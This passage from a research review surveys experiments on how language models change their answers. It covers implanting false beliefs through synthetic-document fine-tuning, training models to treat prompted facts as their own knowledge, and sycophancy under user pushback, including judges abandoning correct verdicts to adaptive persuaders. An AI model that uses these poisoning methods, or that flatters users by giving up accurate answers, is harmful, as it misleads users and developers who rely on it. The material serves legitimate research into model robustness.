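In all these experiments, the text that influenced the model was in its context. A model can also read documents during training, which changes its parameters. For each document, the training program has the model predict every token from the ones before it, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the same text more probable. If thousands of documents presuppose a claim, these adjustments can make the claim more likely to appear in the model's later answers, even when none of the documents is in its context.

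Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller body of text. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes that text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used the method to implant 24 false claims, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The procedure works as follows:

1. The researchers prepare a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences.
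2. A language model lists types of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles. It then comes up with ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them. The main experiments used 40,000 documents per claim, averaging about 500 tokens each.
3. The researchers put a short marker before each document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these steps, the model tends to mention the claim in unrelated conversations.
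4. They train the model to predict the text, leaving the marker out of the error calculation. The training adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

For comparison, the researchers also tried to convey each claim through a system message, using the most convincing of 20 versions written by Claude. Both methods affected work on related tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Both worked less well for claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity.

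Fine-tuning took far more text than prompting to shift a model's position. Models usually began to adopt the implanted claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. That is 10 to 50 times the length of the longest book extracts in Geng and colleagues' experiments. One partisan book in a model's training data would therefore probably change its answers much less than the same book in its context. A network of websites that publishes one claim thousands of times is closer to the scale of these experiments.

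The variety of the documents also mattered. Slocum and colleagues compared varied documents with the same number of paraphrases of the original description. The paraphrases worked about as well when the researchers asked directly about the claim, but much less well on tasks that required the model to apply it. Naphade could not have detected this difference with yes/no questions. Paraphrases might change a model's answer to a question without changing how it reasons about related matters.

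The apparent source of the documents had little effect. Models accepted the claims to the same degree whether the documents named respected people and institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Consistency with the invented world and direct statements of the claim mattered more than realism.

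Synthetic conversations worked about as well as documents if the training covered both the user's and the assistant's messages. There is then little difference between reading and arguing, because the model learns to predict a finished conversation and nobody responds to its messages.

### How the implanted claims held up

Slocum and colleagues challenged the implanted claims in several ways. In one test, they told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim. In a third, Claude Sonnet 4 spent four turns pointing out contradictions and trying to convince the model that the claim was false.

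The fine-tuned models kept most of their implanted claims under all three challenges. In the debates, they often argued back and cited details from the invented world. Models that had received the claims in a system message often abandoned them.

Training instilled the least plausible claims less firmly. A model trained to accept an inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The claim therefore affected only some of the model's answers, which is one reason not to say simply that the model believed it.

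The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B through training and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, with instructions to look for contradictions. None of their four ways of lengthening the reasoning consistently weakened the claims, and the model's position changed partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. In one example, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still answered 450°F. Reasoning may have been a poor check because it relied on the same parameters that the training had altered.

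The researchers also trained simple classifiers to separate true statements from false ones using the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. With both prompting and fine-tuning, the classifiers usually labelled the false claims as true. A stricter classifier, whose training included other implanted claims, could still pick out most of them, but it failed on the most plausible ones, which concerned recent events. A model can therefore maintain an implanted claim under questioning while its activations still distinguish that claim from its other knowledge.

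### Claims in the weights and claims in the context

Clearing the context removes a claim that was supplied only there, but a claim implanted by fine-tuning affects every new conversation with that copy of the model. To remove it, a developer has to discard the altered parameters or train the model again. Slocum and colleagues challenged the implanted claims within a conversation, so those challenges don't show whether the claims would survive later training on other material.

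A claim in the prompt is also easier for a model to drop when someone challenges it, because the model can identify where the claim came from and compare it with what it learned in training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that when the small model Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source.

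They then tried to make the model treat such facts as its own knowledge. They fine-tuned it on synthetic documents about false facts, putting a prompt that stated the fact before each document. To test the model, they put a new false fact in the prompt and counted how often the model acted on it without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. Answers that cited the prompt did not count, so the original model may have used the fact in more than 9% of its answers.

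Sutradhar and Roger also tested push-back by having a user ask the model whether it was sure, then say that authoritative sources contradicted it. The trained model kept the prompted facts more often than the original model did, but less often than models fine-tuned on those particular facts. Further training, which rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, narrowed the gap with the fine-tuned models but did not close it. That reward targeted almost the same behaviour the researchers were measuring, so part of the improvement may be a habit of not citing the prompt.

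These experiments implanted factual claims, and Slocum and colleagues caution that values may behave differently. A model can check a baking temperature against other facts about ovens, but its position on rent control also depends on how the model weighs tenants' interests against owners' rights. Testing whether fine-tuning can implant such a position would require training a model on thousands of documents that argue for it or take it for granted, then challenging the model in the same ways.

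## Experiments in which someone argues with the model

Someone arguing with a model can repeat a claim, object without giving reasons, or give reasons that answer what the model just said. Documents can also repeat claims and give reasons, but they can't adapt to the model's replies, so any advantage unique to arguing should appear mainly when the opponent adapts.

### Repetition and bare objections

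Researchers at the University of Arizona repeated false statements to seven models during long conversations. According to *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, GPT-3.5 was the most vulnerable and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more susceptible on obscure topics, perhaps because their training gave them less to check a claim against. The models all date from early 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

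Some models accepted a false statement, rejected it later and then accepted it again, a pattern the researchers call "reverberation". An experiment that compares only the first and last answers would miss this, and its result would depend on the turn at which it stopped. The team also used increasingly argumentative prompts. DeepSeek-R1 seemed the easiest to persuade, but mostly because it tended to answer sarcastically and the researchers could not reliably interpret the sarcasm.

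Plain disagreement can be enough to change a model's correct answer. For their report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, UNESCO and University College London tested up to 33 models in 13 languages (Global Issues, *AI gets climate science right*, 2026). The models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly (Kitson, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, 2026). The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 of the models by disagreeing, posing as experts or arguing from invented evidence. All 15 gave up a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection, but the report gives no results by model (Illingworth, *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, 2026).

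Illingworth tried the same three kinds of pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using three false claims about the climate. Only ChatGPT gave way, after Illingworth claimed to be a scientist. The test had 27 conversations, too few to rank the three models.

Social pressure from a user can also make a model invent support for a claim. *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, from the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), gives an example. A model will usually say, correctly, that the film *Good Will Hunting* has no scene referring to Adolf Hitler, but under pressure many models agree that there is one and describe it. Researchers led by RIT devised a three-step audit called HAUNT to test how well models stick to the truth under such pressure.

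### From doubt to an adaptive persuader

*Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, compares several kinds of challenge on the same questions. Nine models act as judges. They decide, for example, whether another model's response is safe, whether a text is toxic or whether a machine wrote it. Some tasks ask for one of two verdicts and others for a rating from 1 to 5. Once a judge has answered, it faces one of six kinds of challenge for up to ten turns:

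- **Doubt.** The user asks if the judge is sure and tells it to reconsider.
- **Counterargument.** The user disagrees and gives an argument that a model wrote in advance.
- **Expert.** The user attributes such an argument to a specialist with 15 years of experience.
- **Consensus.** The user says that three independent reviewers all disagree and quotes an argument from each.
- **Mixture.** The user rotates through the first four in random order.
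- **Adaptive persuader.** Another model reads the whole conversation and writes each message to attack the judge's latest reasoning.

The figures below are the percentages of verdicts that differed from the original after one turn and after ten. A rating counts as changed only if it moved by at least two points.

| Challenge | Two-way verdict, turn 1 | Two-way verdict, turn 10 | Rating, turn 1 | Rating, turn 10 |
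|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 14.0 | 26.7 | 0.5 | 12.3 |
| Counterargument | 19.4 | 24.0 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| Expert | 21.5 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| Consensus | 32.3 | 43.5 | 22.0 | 39.6 |
| Mixture | 21.7 | 37.1 | 8.5 | 23.7 |
| Adaptive persuader | 30.5 | 54.5 | 10.2 | 44.5 |

Chance explains little of this. When the researchers repeated questions, added random characters to the prompt or swapped the order of opposing arguments, each model changed only 2% to 9% of its verdicts on average across these checks.

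The paper's abstract reports that the adaptive persuader changed 62% to 91% of verdicts, which is higher than the figures in the table. That range counts a verdict as changed if any of three persuaders changed it, so it overstates what a single persuader achieved. The abstract's range for scripted challenges, 25% to 71%, matches only the consensus challenge on two-way verdicts. On some rating tasks, the counterargument changed as few as 2% of judgments in ten turns.

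### New reasons or persistence

On both scales, giving one argument on the first turn changed the verdict about 5 percentage points more often than expressing doubt did. By the tenth turn, repeatedly asking a model if it was sure changed about as many verdicts as repeating an argument, so much of the counterargument's eventual effect may have come simply from the disagreement.

Persisting without new material soon stopped changing verdicts, however. The doubt, counterargument and expert challenges had little further effect after the second turn, and the consensus challenge levelled off around the fourth. Only the adaptive persuader kept gaining on every turn. Averaged over the two scales, its first message changed about 20% of verdicts, and each later one added about 3 percentage points.

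Variety alone does not explain the adaptive persuader's success. The mixture also changed from turn to turn, but it used arguments written in advance, and it did worse than the repeated consensus challenge in 13 of the 14 judging tasks. Most of the mixture's messages were weaker than the consensus challenge, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of giving new reasons instead of repeating old ones. Besides answering the judge's reasons, the adaptive persuader could use emotional appeals, point out inconsistencies and reframe the question. Sending its messages to a judge that had given different reasons would show how much its success depended on answering the judge's own reasons.

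The result of the consensus challenge is also ambiguous. *Jagged Judges* treats the challenge as a test of conformity, but it contains three arguments by three different models, whereas the counterargument and expert challenges contain one each. Its larger effect could come from the extra arguments, the claim that three reviewers agree, or both. If the extra arguments are responsible, a document containing all three might shift a model's position just as much.

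The type of answer also affects how quickly a model appears to move. A judge limited to two verdicts tended to switch immediately or not at all, while ratings drifted over several turns. If an experiment using ratings had stopped after one message, the adaptive persuader would have appeared weaker than the consensus challenge, even though the persuader had the larger effect by the end.

### Which verdicts change

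When the judges changed their verdict on an item with a known answer, they usually moved away from that answer. They did so in 56% to 63% of changes under the scripted challenges and in 70% under the adaptive persuader. The paper concludes that the judges' tendency to defer outweighs accurate reassessment.

The figures show that pressure made the judges less accurate overall, but not that the judges gave up correct verdicts more readily than wrong ones. The opponent always argued against the judge's first verdict, whether or not it was right. If a judge starts out right on 70% of the items and abandons right and wrong verdicts at the same rate, 70% of its changes will be new errors.

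A judge that never changed its answer would also keep its mistakes. In the University of Arizona experiments, four of the seven models corrected all their errors when they had a second chance. *AI's peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026), from Singapore's public research agency A*STAR, describes DuET-PD, a test that measures changes of stance over several turns of both misleading and corrective persuasion. The test's developers also devised a training method that uses examples of both kinds, because a model trained only to resist could ignore good corrections.

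Disagreement among the nine judges before any challenge was the best predictor that a verdict would change. Verdicts also changed more often on items that had divided human annotators. On one safety dataset, the consensus challenge changed 37.0% of two-way verdicts on those items, compared with 26.6% on items where the annotators were unanimous. These findings support the suspicion that Geng and colleagues saw large shifts in their debates partly because they chose questions that divided the models.

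*Jagged Judges* also selected difficult items. In a random sample from the same dataset, the scripted challenges changed verdicts less often, by 5 to 13 percentage points. The adaptive persuaders did equally well in both samples, with at least one of the three changing about 70% of verdicts in each.

A model's consistency across repeated trials did not predict whether it would keep its verdicts under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent judge when trials were repeated without pressure, but it changed 44% of its verdicts under sustained pressure.

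Reasoning before answering may have helped more. The only three judges that ran with reasoning switched on were also the most resistant. Averaged over all six challenges, Grok 4.1 Reasoning kept 81% of its verdicts, Gemini 3 Flash 80% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79%. Grok 4.1 without reasoning kept 65%. GPT-5, which also changed most in Geng and colleagues' debates, kept only 42%. The paper does not test the effect of reasoning directly, and the models differ in other ways, but the gap between the two versions of Grok makes reasoning a plausible explanation.

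### Contested opinions

Opinions, unlike safety verdicts, usually have no reference labels. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* tested 13 models in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, including gun access, pension reform, vaccines and free will. Claude Opus 4.6 played a supporter of the claim, an opponent and an undecided user on each topic. In each five-turn conversation, the simulated user either kept asking for the model's opinion (direct probing) or argued without ever asking for it (indirect probing).

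The researchers called a model sycophantic on a topic if it ended up agreeing with both the supporter and the opponent. The median model did this on 50.0% of topics under direct probing and 78.9% under indirect probing. The second median is about 1.6 times the first, although the researchers describe the increase as two- to threefold. Llama 4 Maverick's rate rose from 34.2% to 94.7%. Several models made concessions on vaccines, climate change or evolution when a user argued against the scientific consensus.

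The two kinds of probing measure slightly different things. In the indirect version, nobody asked for the assistant's opinion, so another model judged whether it had conceded the user's arguments. A polite assistant might grant that an argument is strong without adopting its conclusion. In the direct version, supporters and opponents also argued for their views, so the comparison is not simply between asking and arguing.

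Claude Haiku 4.5 was sycophantic on only 7.9% of topics under indirect probing and often pushed back whichever side the user took. Kimi K2 gave way less often when the user argued (23.7%) than when the user asked for its opinion (31.6%).

For a sample of conversations, the researchers had the judging model classify every reply. Of the 289 usable conversations, 31.5% kept the same verdict from the first turn to the fifth. In another 49.1%, the model began neutral or refused to answer and ended up taking a side, so at most about a fifth can have switched sides.

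Some of the apparent movement may also be judging error. When the researchers reworded the judging model's instructions, it gave the same verdict 92% of the time. If each verdict had an independent 4% chance of being wrong, two verdicts on the same reply would disagree about 8% of the time, which matches that result. Over five turns, a 4% error rate would make nearly a fifth of conversations seem to show a change even if the model's position never changed (1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 0.18).

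Even so, the models clearly drifted towards the user's position. When the user had taken a side, the share of replies that matched it rose over the five turns from 22% to 71% under direct probing and from 41% to 78% under indirect probing. Many models started direct conversations by saying that an AI has no opinions, so they had more room to shift. Arguments produced more agreement immediately. The simulated user could respond to each reply, so the continued gains resemble those of the adaptive persuader in *Jagged Judges*.

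### Does a better persuader help?

The same researchers varied the model that played the user. On topics where the assistant had stayed neutral with an undecided user, Claude Opus 4.6 brought the assistant to its side in 83.6% of conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 80.9% and the small Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4 in 77.3%. On topics where the assistant had already taken a side, Opus reversed the assistant's position in 71.0% of conversations, Haiku in 59.3% and Sabiazinho in 58.6%.

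The paper concludes that a persuader's ability matters only when the model being persuaded already holds an opinion. The evidence for that difference is weak. Opus beat Sabiazinho by 12.4 points on held positions and 6.3 points on neutral ones, but the neutral test had only 110 conversations per persuader. The margin of error for the neutral test is about 10 points if the conversations are treated as independent, so the true gap on neutral positions could be as large as the gap on held ones.

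The second test shows that stronger persuaders are better at changing a position the model has already taken. Persistence alone would not explain the difference, because every persuader had five turns. But even the weakest persuader succeeded more than half the time, and it is unclear how much of that success depended on the quality of its arguments.

### Live conversations with people

Real people may not keep pressing the model the way simulated users are instructed to. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 166 people debate GPT-4o on everyday controversies, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers for children. The researchers prompted GPT-4o to take the side opposite the participant's. Each conversation lasted at least ten minutes and included at least five messages from the participant. In one group, GPT-4o also had personal information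 about the participant.

On a five-point scale, people's ratings changed by an average of 0.87 points with the standard chatbot and 0.93 with the personalized one. Neither change differed significantly from the 0.75 points in a group that read a static statement. GPT-4o's ratings changed by 1.19 points as the standard chatbot and 1.48 as the personalized one. It usually softened its stance without switching to the participant's side.

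The comparison probably exaggerates how persuadable the model was. Jiang and colleagues measured people's opinions before and after the conversation, but measured GPT-4o's only afterwards, because the prompt assigned its starting stance. Some of the measured change may therefore have been GPT-4o failing to stay in its assigned role, since it might have given a milder rating even after a conversation with no opposition.

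Both people and GPT-4o changed their stance less often as conversations went on, and from about the twenty-first turn both mostly kept their positions. This is consistent with the steady gains of the adaptive persuader, since a model can keep shifting while each new message adds less than the first. The late turns also come only from people who chose to keep talking, perhaps because their model was unusually hard to persuade or because they enjoyed the argument.

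Logical appeals were the strategy people used most, and 41% of them preceded a change in GPT-4o's stance. According to the paper's abstract, personal stories were the most likely to trigger change, but the rate in the text is 40% for both stories and emotional appeals, about the same as for logical appeals. People also chose their strategies as the conversation developed, so they might have told a story when GPT-4o was already starting to change its stance.

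### Do the same arguments persuade models and people?

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* compares what persuades people with what persuades models, using posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change it. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. Eight models played the original poster and decided whether each reply changed "their" view.

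The models agreed with the posters only slightly more often than chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178. Because exactly half the replies had succeeded, kappa here has a simple relation to the error rate:

κ = 1 − 2 × (share of wrong judgments)

The best model, GPT-5.5, was right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models agreed with one another much more than with people. Some of the disagreement with people comes from the data, since a poster might ignore a persuasive reply or change their mind without saying so.

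Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both people and models. New vocabulary and confident language also made replies more persuasive to people, while models were more often persuaded by replies that stayed close to the wording of the post. Models were also harder to persuade when the original post was long, an effect more than three times as strong as in people. A long post puts more of the original argument into the context, which may help the model maintain that position.

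Purely emotional replies persuaded people 41.7% of the time and models 24.3%. Those figures come from only about 60 replies, because most emotional appeals on the forum also included reasoning. Replies that combined reasoning, emotion and credibility had the highest success rates with both, persuading people 57.1% of the time and models 65.9%.

The role a model played affected its answers more than most features of the arguments did. When the researchers asked the models to predict, as observers, whether a reply would change the poster's mind, all eight said yes less often than when they played the poster. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of replies as the poster, but as an observer it predicted that about 20% would succeed. Its error rate was nearly the same in both roles, so observing made it more sceptical but no better at recognizing the arguments that had worked.

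One explanation is that a model is less likely to accommodate an argument addressed to someone else. This would fit *BayesBench*, in which taking part in a conversation biased models towards the user. But the observer also answers a different question. A model may judge that a stranger on Reddit is unlikely to admit to being wrong, even if it judges the reply convincing.

### Models arguing against their own view

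Three of the judges in *Jagged Judges* also served as adaptive persuaders, so in some conversations a model argued with another copy of itself. The persuading copy had to argue against the verdict the judging copy had just given.

| Persuader | Verdicts changed in itself (%) | In models from the same company (%) | In other companies' models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 | 62 | 47 |
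| GPT-5.4 | 69 | 72 | 62 |
| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | 19 | 55 | 36 |

Claude Opus might be good at finding the weak points in its own reasoning, as the paper suggests. But the rate at which a challenger changes verdicts also depends on how easily the judge is persuaded. Grok 4.1 Reasoning resisted challenges better than any other judge, which would explain why it changed so few of its own verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a fairer comparison for Opus because the two were about equally persuadable overall. Opus changed 70% of its own verdicts, modestly more than the 62% of Sonnet's that it changed.

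Opus was much harder to move in the Brazilian experiments. When it had already taken a side on a contested topic, no simulated user, including one played by Opus, got it to reverse its position in more than 27% of conversations. Those conversations had five turns instead of ten, and they concerned opinions on public issues instead of borderline classifications. A model's success in arguing against itself evidently varies.

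Students who gave improvised talks in earlier experiments moved towards the side they had argued. *Jagged Judges* doesn't test whether models do the same, because it measures the copy that hears the arguments, not the copy that writes them. Jiang and colleagues did question the model that had been arguing, and GPT-4o ended up further from its assigned side than its intended starting position. If writing arguments for that side moved GPT-4o towards it, the effect was too weak to offset the participant's objections and any drift out of the role.

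## Experiments that isolate placement, source and prior commitment

Reading and arguing differ in many ways, but several experiments from the second half of 2026 each hold a claim fixed and vary only its position in the prompt, its source, or whether the context already contains an answer. All of them use factual questions with known answers, so changes are easy to score, but the experiments don't show whether political and moral positions shift in the same way.

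### Where the claim sits

People usually give a model a document before asking about it, but an opponent's objection comes after the question. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested whether this order matters by moving one short paragraph to different places in an otherwise fixed prompt.

Ni tested Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult academic multiple-choice questions, and cut each question to four options. For the placement experiment, Ni chose 300 questions that the model had answered correctly in all seven screening trials. With no advice in the prompt, the model got 0.9% of them wrong. The added paragraph was a note that named the wrong option the model was most likely to choose. Some versions made only the claim, such as "The answer is B", and others followed it with a persuasive but false argument written by another model. The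 table shows the percentage of wrong answers, averaged over two speakers and over confident and hesitant wording.

| Added paragraph | End of system message | User message, before the question | User message, after the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | 10.9 | 14.3 | 21.7 |
| Claim with false argument | 61.7 | 67.2 | 40.4 |

The bare claim did most harm when it came last, just before the model answered. The argument did most harm before the question.

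To measure how much the argument changed the effect of placement, Ni used a difference in differences. Moving the paragraph from after the options to the system message has this effect on errors:

bare claim: 10.9 − 21.7 = −10.8 points

claim with argument: 61.7 − 40.4 = +21.3 points

difference: 21.3 − (−10.8) = 32.1 points

The bare claim is the same paragraph without the argument, so it serves as the baseline. Ni reports 31.8 points, which is slightly lower because it uses only the trials in which the model finished its answer in all four conditions. The same calculation for the top of the user message gives 34.2 points from the table and 34.8 from Ni's matched trials.

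The type of message mattered much less than position. The end of the system message and the top of the user message both come just before the question, and moving the paragraph between them changed errors by 3.4 points for the bare claim and 5.6 for the argument. The paragraph caused fewer errors in the system message, although system messages usually carry more authority. An experiment that compares a system note before the question with a user's note after it therefore mostly measures the effect of position.

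The length that an argument adds to the paragraph does not explain the reversal. When Ni replaced the argument with everyday sentences of about the same length, the claim still did the most harm when it came after the options. One possible explanation, which Ni did not test, is that a language model processes text in order, so only an argument that comes before the question and its options can affect how the model processes them.

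The result for arguments is firmer than the result for bare claims. With an independently written prompt, the false argument again caused far more errors before the question (61.5%) than after the options (37.4%). The bare claim caused 12.5% errors before the question and 15.0% after the options, a much smaller difference than with the original wording. Even with the original wording, most of the difference came from confident notes attributed to an authority. A confident note from the session's organiser caused 19.9% errors in the system message and 49.9% after the options, while a hesitant note from another participant caused 5.0% and 6.6%.

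These results come from one model and one benchmark. The model wrote only a few sentences of reasoning before each answer, with its longer thinking mode off, and the paragraphs were far shorter than a book. If the pattern holds more widely, a document that argues a case has an advantage simply because it usually comes before the question. An opponent who gives the same argument later would have to make up for that with something else, such as relevance or good replies.

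### What the context already contains

An opponent in a debate also faces a model that has already answered. Ni tested the effect of an earlier answer using 100 questions on which the model was less certain, having answered them correctly in three to five of seven screening trials. The model first answered each question on its own. Ni then put its reasoning and answer into a new prompt, followed by a note that another participant had chosen a different option. Some prompts presented the reasoning and answer as the model's own earlier reply, and others as another participant's solution.

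The table covers cases in which the first answer was correct. It shows the percentage that ended up wrong.

| Text before the advice | No advice | Bare wrong claim | Wrong claim with false argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.2 | 27.6 | 40.2 |
| Correct solution, shown as the model's own | 2.1 | 1.9 | 20.5 |
| Correct solution, shown as another participant's | 0.0 | 1.0 | 16.1 |
| Correct final answer only, shown as the model's own | 3.7 | 8.4 | 30.9 |

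The bare wrong claim raised errors by 22.4 points (27.6 − 5.2) when nothing came before it. The claim had almost no effect after a correct worked solution, and the false argument had about half its usual effect. Attributing the solution to the model or to someone else made no detectable difference, although the experiment could have missed a difference of about five points. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from having a worked solution in the context, not from the model staying consistent with its own earlier answer. Filler of similar length, such as "Let me think about this carefully", gave no detectable protection.

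The same mechanism preserved mistakes. When the model's first answer was wrong and nothing preceded the advice, a bare claim naming the right option led it to the correct answer 80.2% of the time. This fell to 44.8% when the context included the wrong solution attributed to another participant, and to 23.3% when the solution appeared as the model's own. Part of the latter drop was unrelated to the advice, because even without advice the model corrected itself less often when its own solution was present (8.5% instead of 21.4%). After adjusting for that, including the model's own solution reduced the benefit of the correct claim by about 40 points (95% interval 15 to 64). With that solution in the context, a correct argument still fixed 71.4% of the mistakes, far more than a bare claim did.

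Prior commitment should therefore make a model harder to move in a debate than during reading, because in a debate its answer and reasons are usually already in the context. Geng and colleagues nevertheless found larger shifts after debate in most of their comparisons. If Ni's result applies to contested questions too, the choice of questions or the opponents' replies must have more than offset the effect of prior commitment. An agent that writes down a provisional answer before searching might likewise be harder to mislead, but also slower to correct a bad first guess.

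*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found no such protection. The experiment tested small open models at several stages of training, with the sentence "I think the answer is X" placed either before a question or in the user's reply to the model's answer. In models that had gone through post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, the sentence changed 12% to 52% of correct answers when it came before the question and 61% to 100% when it came in the reply.

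Several differences from Ni's experiment could explain this. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the models had answered with only a letter and no reasoning. That cannot be the whole explanation, since a final answer without reasoning still protected Qwen3.5-27B against a bare claim. The objection also came from the user instead of another participant, and it came last, where bare claims did more harm in Ni's original prompt. The models' confidence did not protect them much. OLMo-2 abandoned all of its most confident answers, although Qwen2.5 abandoned only about a quarter of its own.

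Comparing stages of training suggests why a user's reply is so effective. Base models, which have had no post-training, mostly kept their answers when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every post-trained version gave up more answers than its base model. However, every base model already moved towards claims placed before the question. Models may therefore respond to claims in a text largely because they learned to predict text, and give way to objections largely because they were trained as assistants. Yao and colleagues tested only two turns, mostly on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and read the answer from a single letter, so larger models that reason first may differ.

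### Who makes the claim

Shapira and colleagues kept the question and the wrong answer fixed and varied the answer's source. They tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on MMLU-Pro questions that each model had answered correctly on its own. An added sentence attributed the wrong answer to the user, a friend, an expert, a reference work or several independent sources. In another condition, the model called a lookup tool, which returned the wrong answer.

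All four models followed credible outside sources, especially the tool result, far more often than they followed the user. The user's opinion had more effect than that of a third party without credentials. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as right 90% of the time rather than 50% or 20%. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's answer.

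When a user reported that the tool had returned the answer, most models moved nearly as far as they did after a real tool call, so a user can gain much of a tool's credibility by claiming to have consulted it. The influence of a tool result therefore seems to come mainly from what it appears to prove, not from the type of message that carries it. This is consistent with the small difference Ni found between system and user messages.

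Presenting evidence as the user's opinion can make a model less likely to correct a wrong answer, even when the content of the evidence is unchanged. Ma and colleagues gave models that had answered wrongly a passage supporting the right answer, introduced either as a reference note or as the user's own claim, with the words "I think". The average correction rate was lower with "I think" than with the reference note in all four models. It fell from 60.7% to 53.9% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.7% to 40.0% in Qwen3-8B.

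Credentials seem to sway models more when they belong to a third party than when users claim them for themselves. In Ni's placement experiment, attributing the note to a professor or the organiser instead of another participant raised error by about 10 points for a bare claim and 25 for one with an argument. The increase was nearly the same for the professor and the organiser. Confident wording had a similar effect, raising error by 16 points for the bare claim and 27 for the one with an argument.

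*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) compared 21 ways of stating an opinion, using 14 open models and about 42,000 short factual questions. Telling the model that the user was an expert, would evaluate the answer or would be let down by a mistake changed little, with average accuracy varying by at most 2 percentage points within each of these types of framing. The speaker's confidence and the choice of outside source mattered more. Another AI was the least persuasive outside source, which may matter when models debate each other.

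The largest effect came from presenting a wrong opinion as shared: "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" This reduced accuracy by 29 points, compared with 16 for an opinion attributed to an expert. But the wording may also change the task, because a model could reasonably interpret the question as a request for the group's opinion, which the prompt has already given. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing an opinion that the user shares with a third party instead.

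Naming an option can make a model more likely to choose it, so some of the influence attributed to sources may not come from their endorsement. Yao and colleagues tested the sentence "One of the listed options is X," which names an option without endorsing it. On general-knowledge questions, it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that X was the answer. Comparing two sources that name the same option avoids this problem, but comparing a source's claim with no claim overstates the source's authority. The same effect could make a long document more persuasive if it keeps mentioning one policy.

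### Who will see the answer

Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see their answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief moved the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. Researchers often describe sycophancy as an attempt to win the user's approval. If models agreed for that reason, they should have agreed less when only the grader would see the answer.

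The models understood the instructions. They could identify who would receive the answer and used that information in a separate task where the best choice depended on it. The result is evidence against the idea that models work out whom to please each time they answer.

This result does not show that approval played no part in training. A model that learned to agree because people rewarded agreement might still agree when no one can see its answer. Both prompts also specified that the score depended only on factual accuracy, which may have reduced any incentive to please the user even when the user could see the answer.

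### Shared weights

The models that yielded least to users also tended to yield least to credible sources. In a test where half the suggestions were correct and half were wrong, Shapira and colleagues found these adoption rates:

| Model | Adopted the user's claims (%) | Adopted credible sources' claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78 | 98 |

Opus's score in the first column does not show that it was more reliable than Sonnet. In this test, the correct suggestions went to questions the model had initially got wrong, and the wrong ones to questions it had got right. A model that followed every correct suggestion and no wrong one would score 50%. If the two halves count equally, Opus's 27% means that it rejected at least 46% of the correct suggestions from credible sources, and Sonnet's 98% means that it accepted at least 96% of the wrong ones. Opus was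 too reluctant to accept correct claims from credible sources and Sonnet too ready to accept wrong ones, although neither could tell from the source description which claims were true.

A correlation across models could arise because some models are less likely to change any of their answers. To look for shared causes inside a model, Shapira and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, removed some of the weights that support agreement with users, and tested how each model then responded to other sources.

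They first collected 512 examples for each model in which it gave way to a user. For every eligible weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the loss, a number that rises as a response becomes less likely:

predicted change in loss ≈ −w × (∂loss/∂w)

A large positive value means removing the weight should make the sycophantic response less likely. The researchers averaged this value over the examples, protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, and set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights (about one in ten million) to zero. None of the examples contained a claim from an outside source.

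On new questions, the share of answers that Llama changed under the user's influence fell from 57.4% to 37.5%. When the user pushed back after an answer, the share fell from 84.7% to 48.6%. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect. The altered models performed about as well as before on reading, factual knowledge and coding, so general damage probably doesn't explain the drops.

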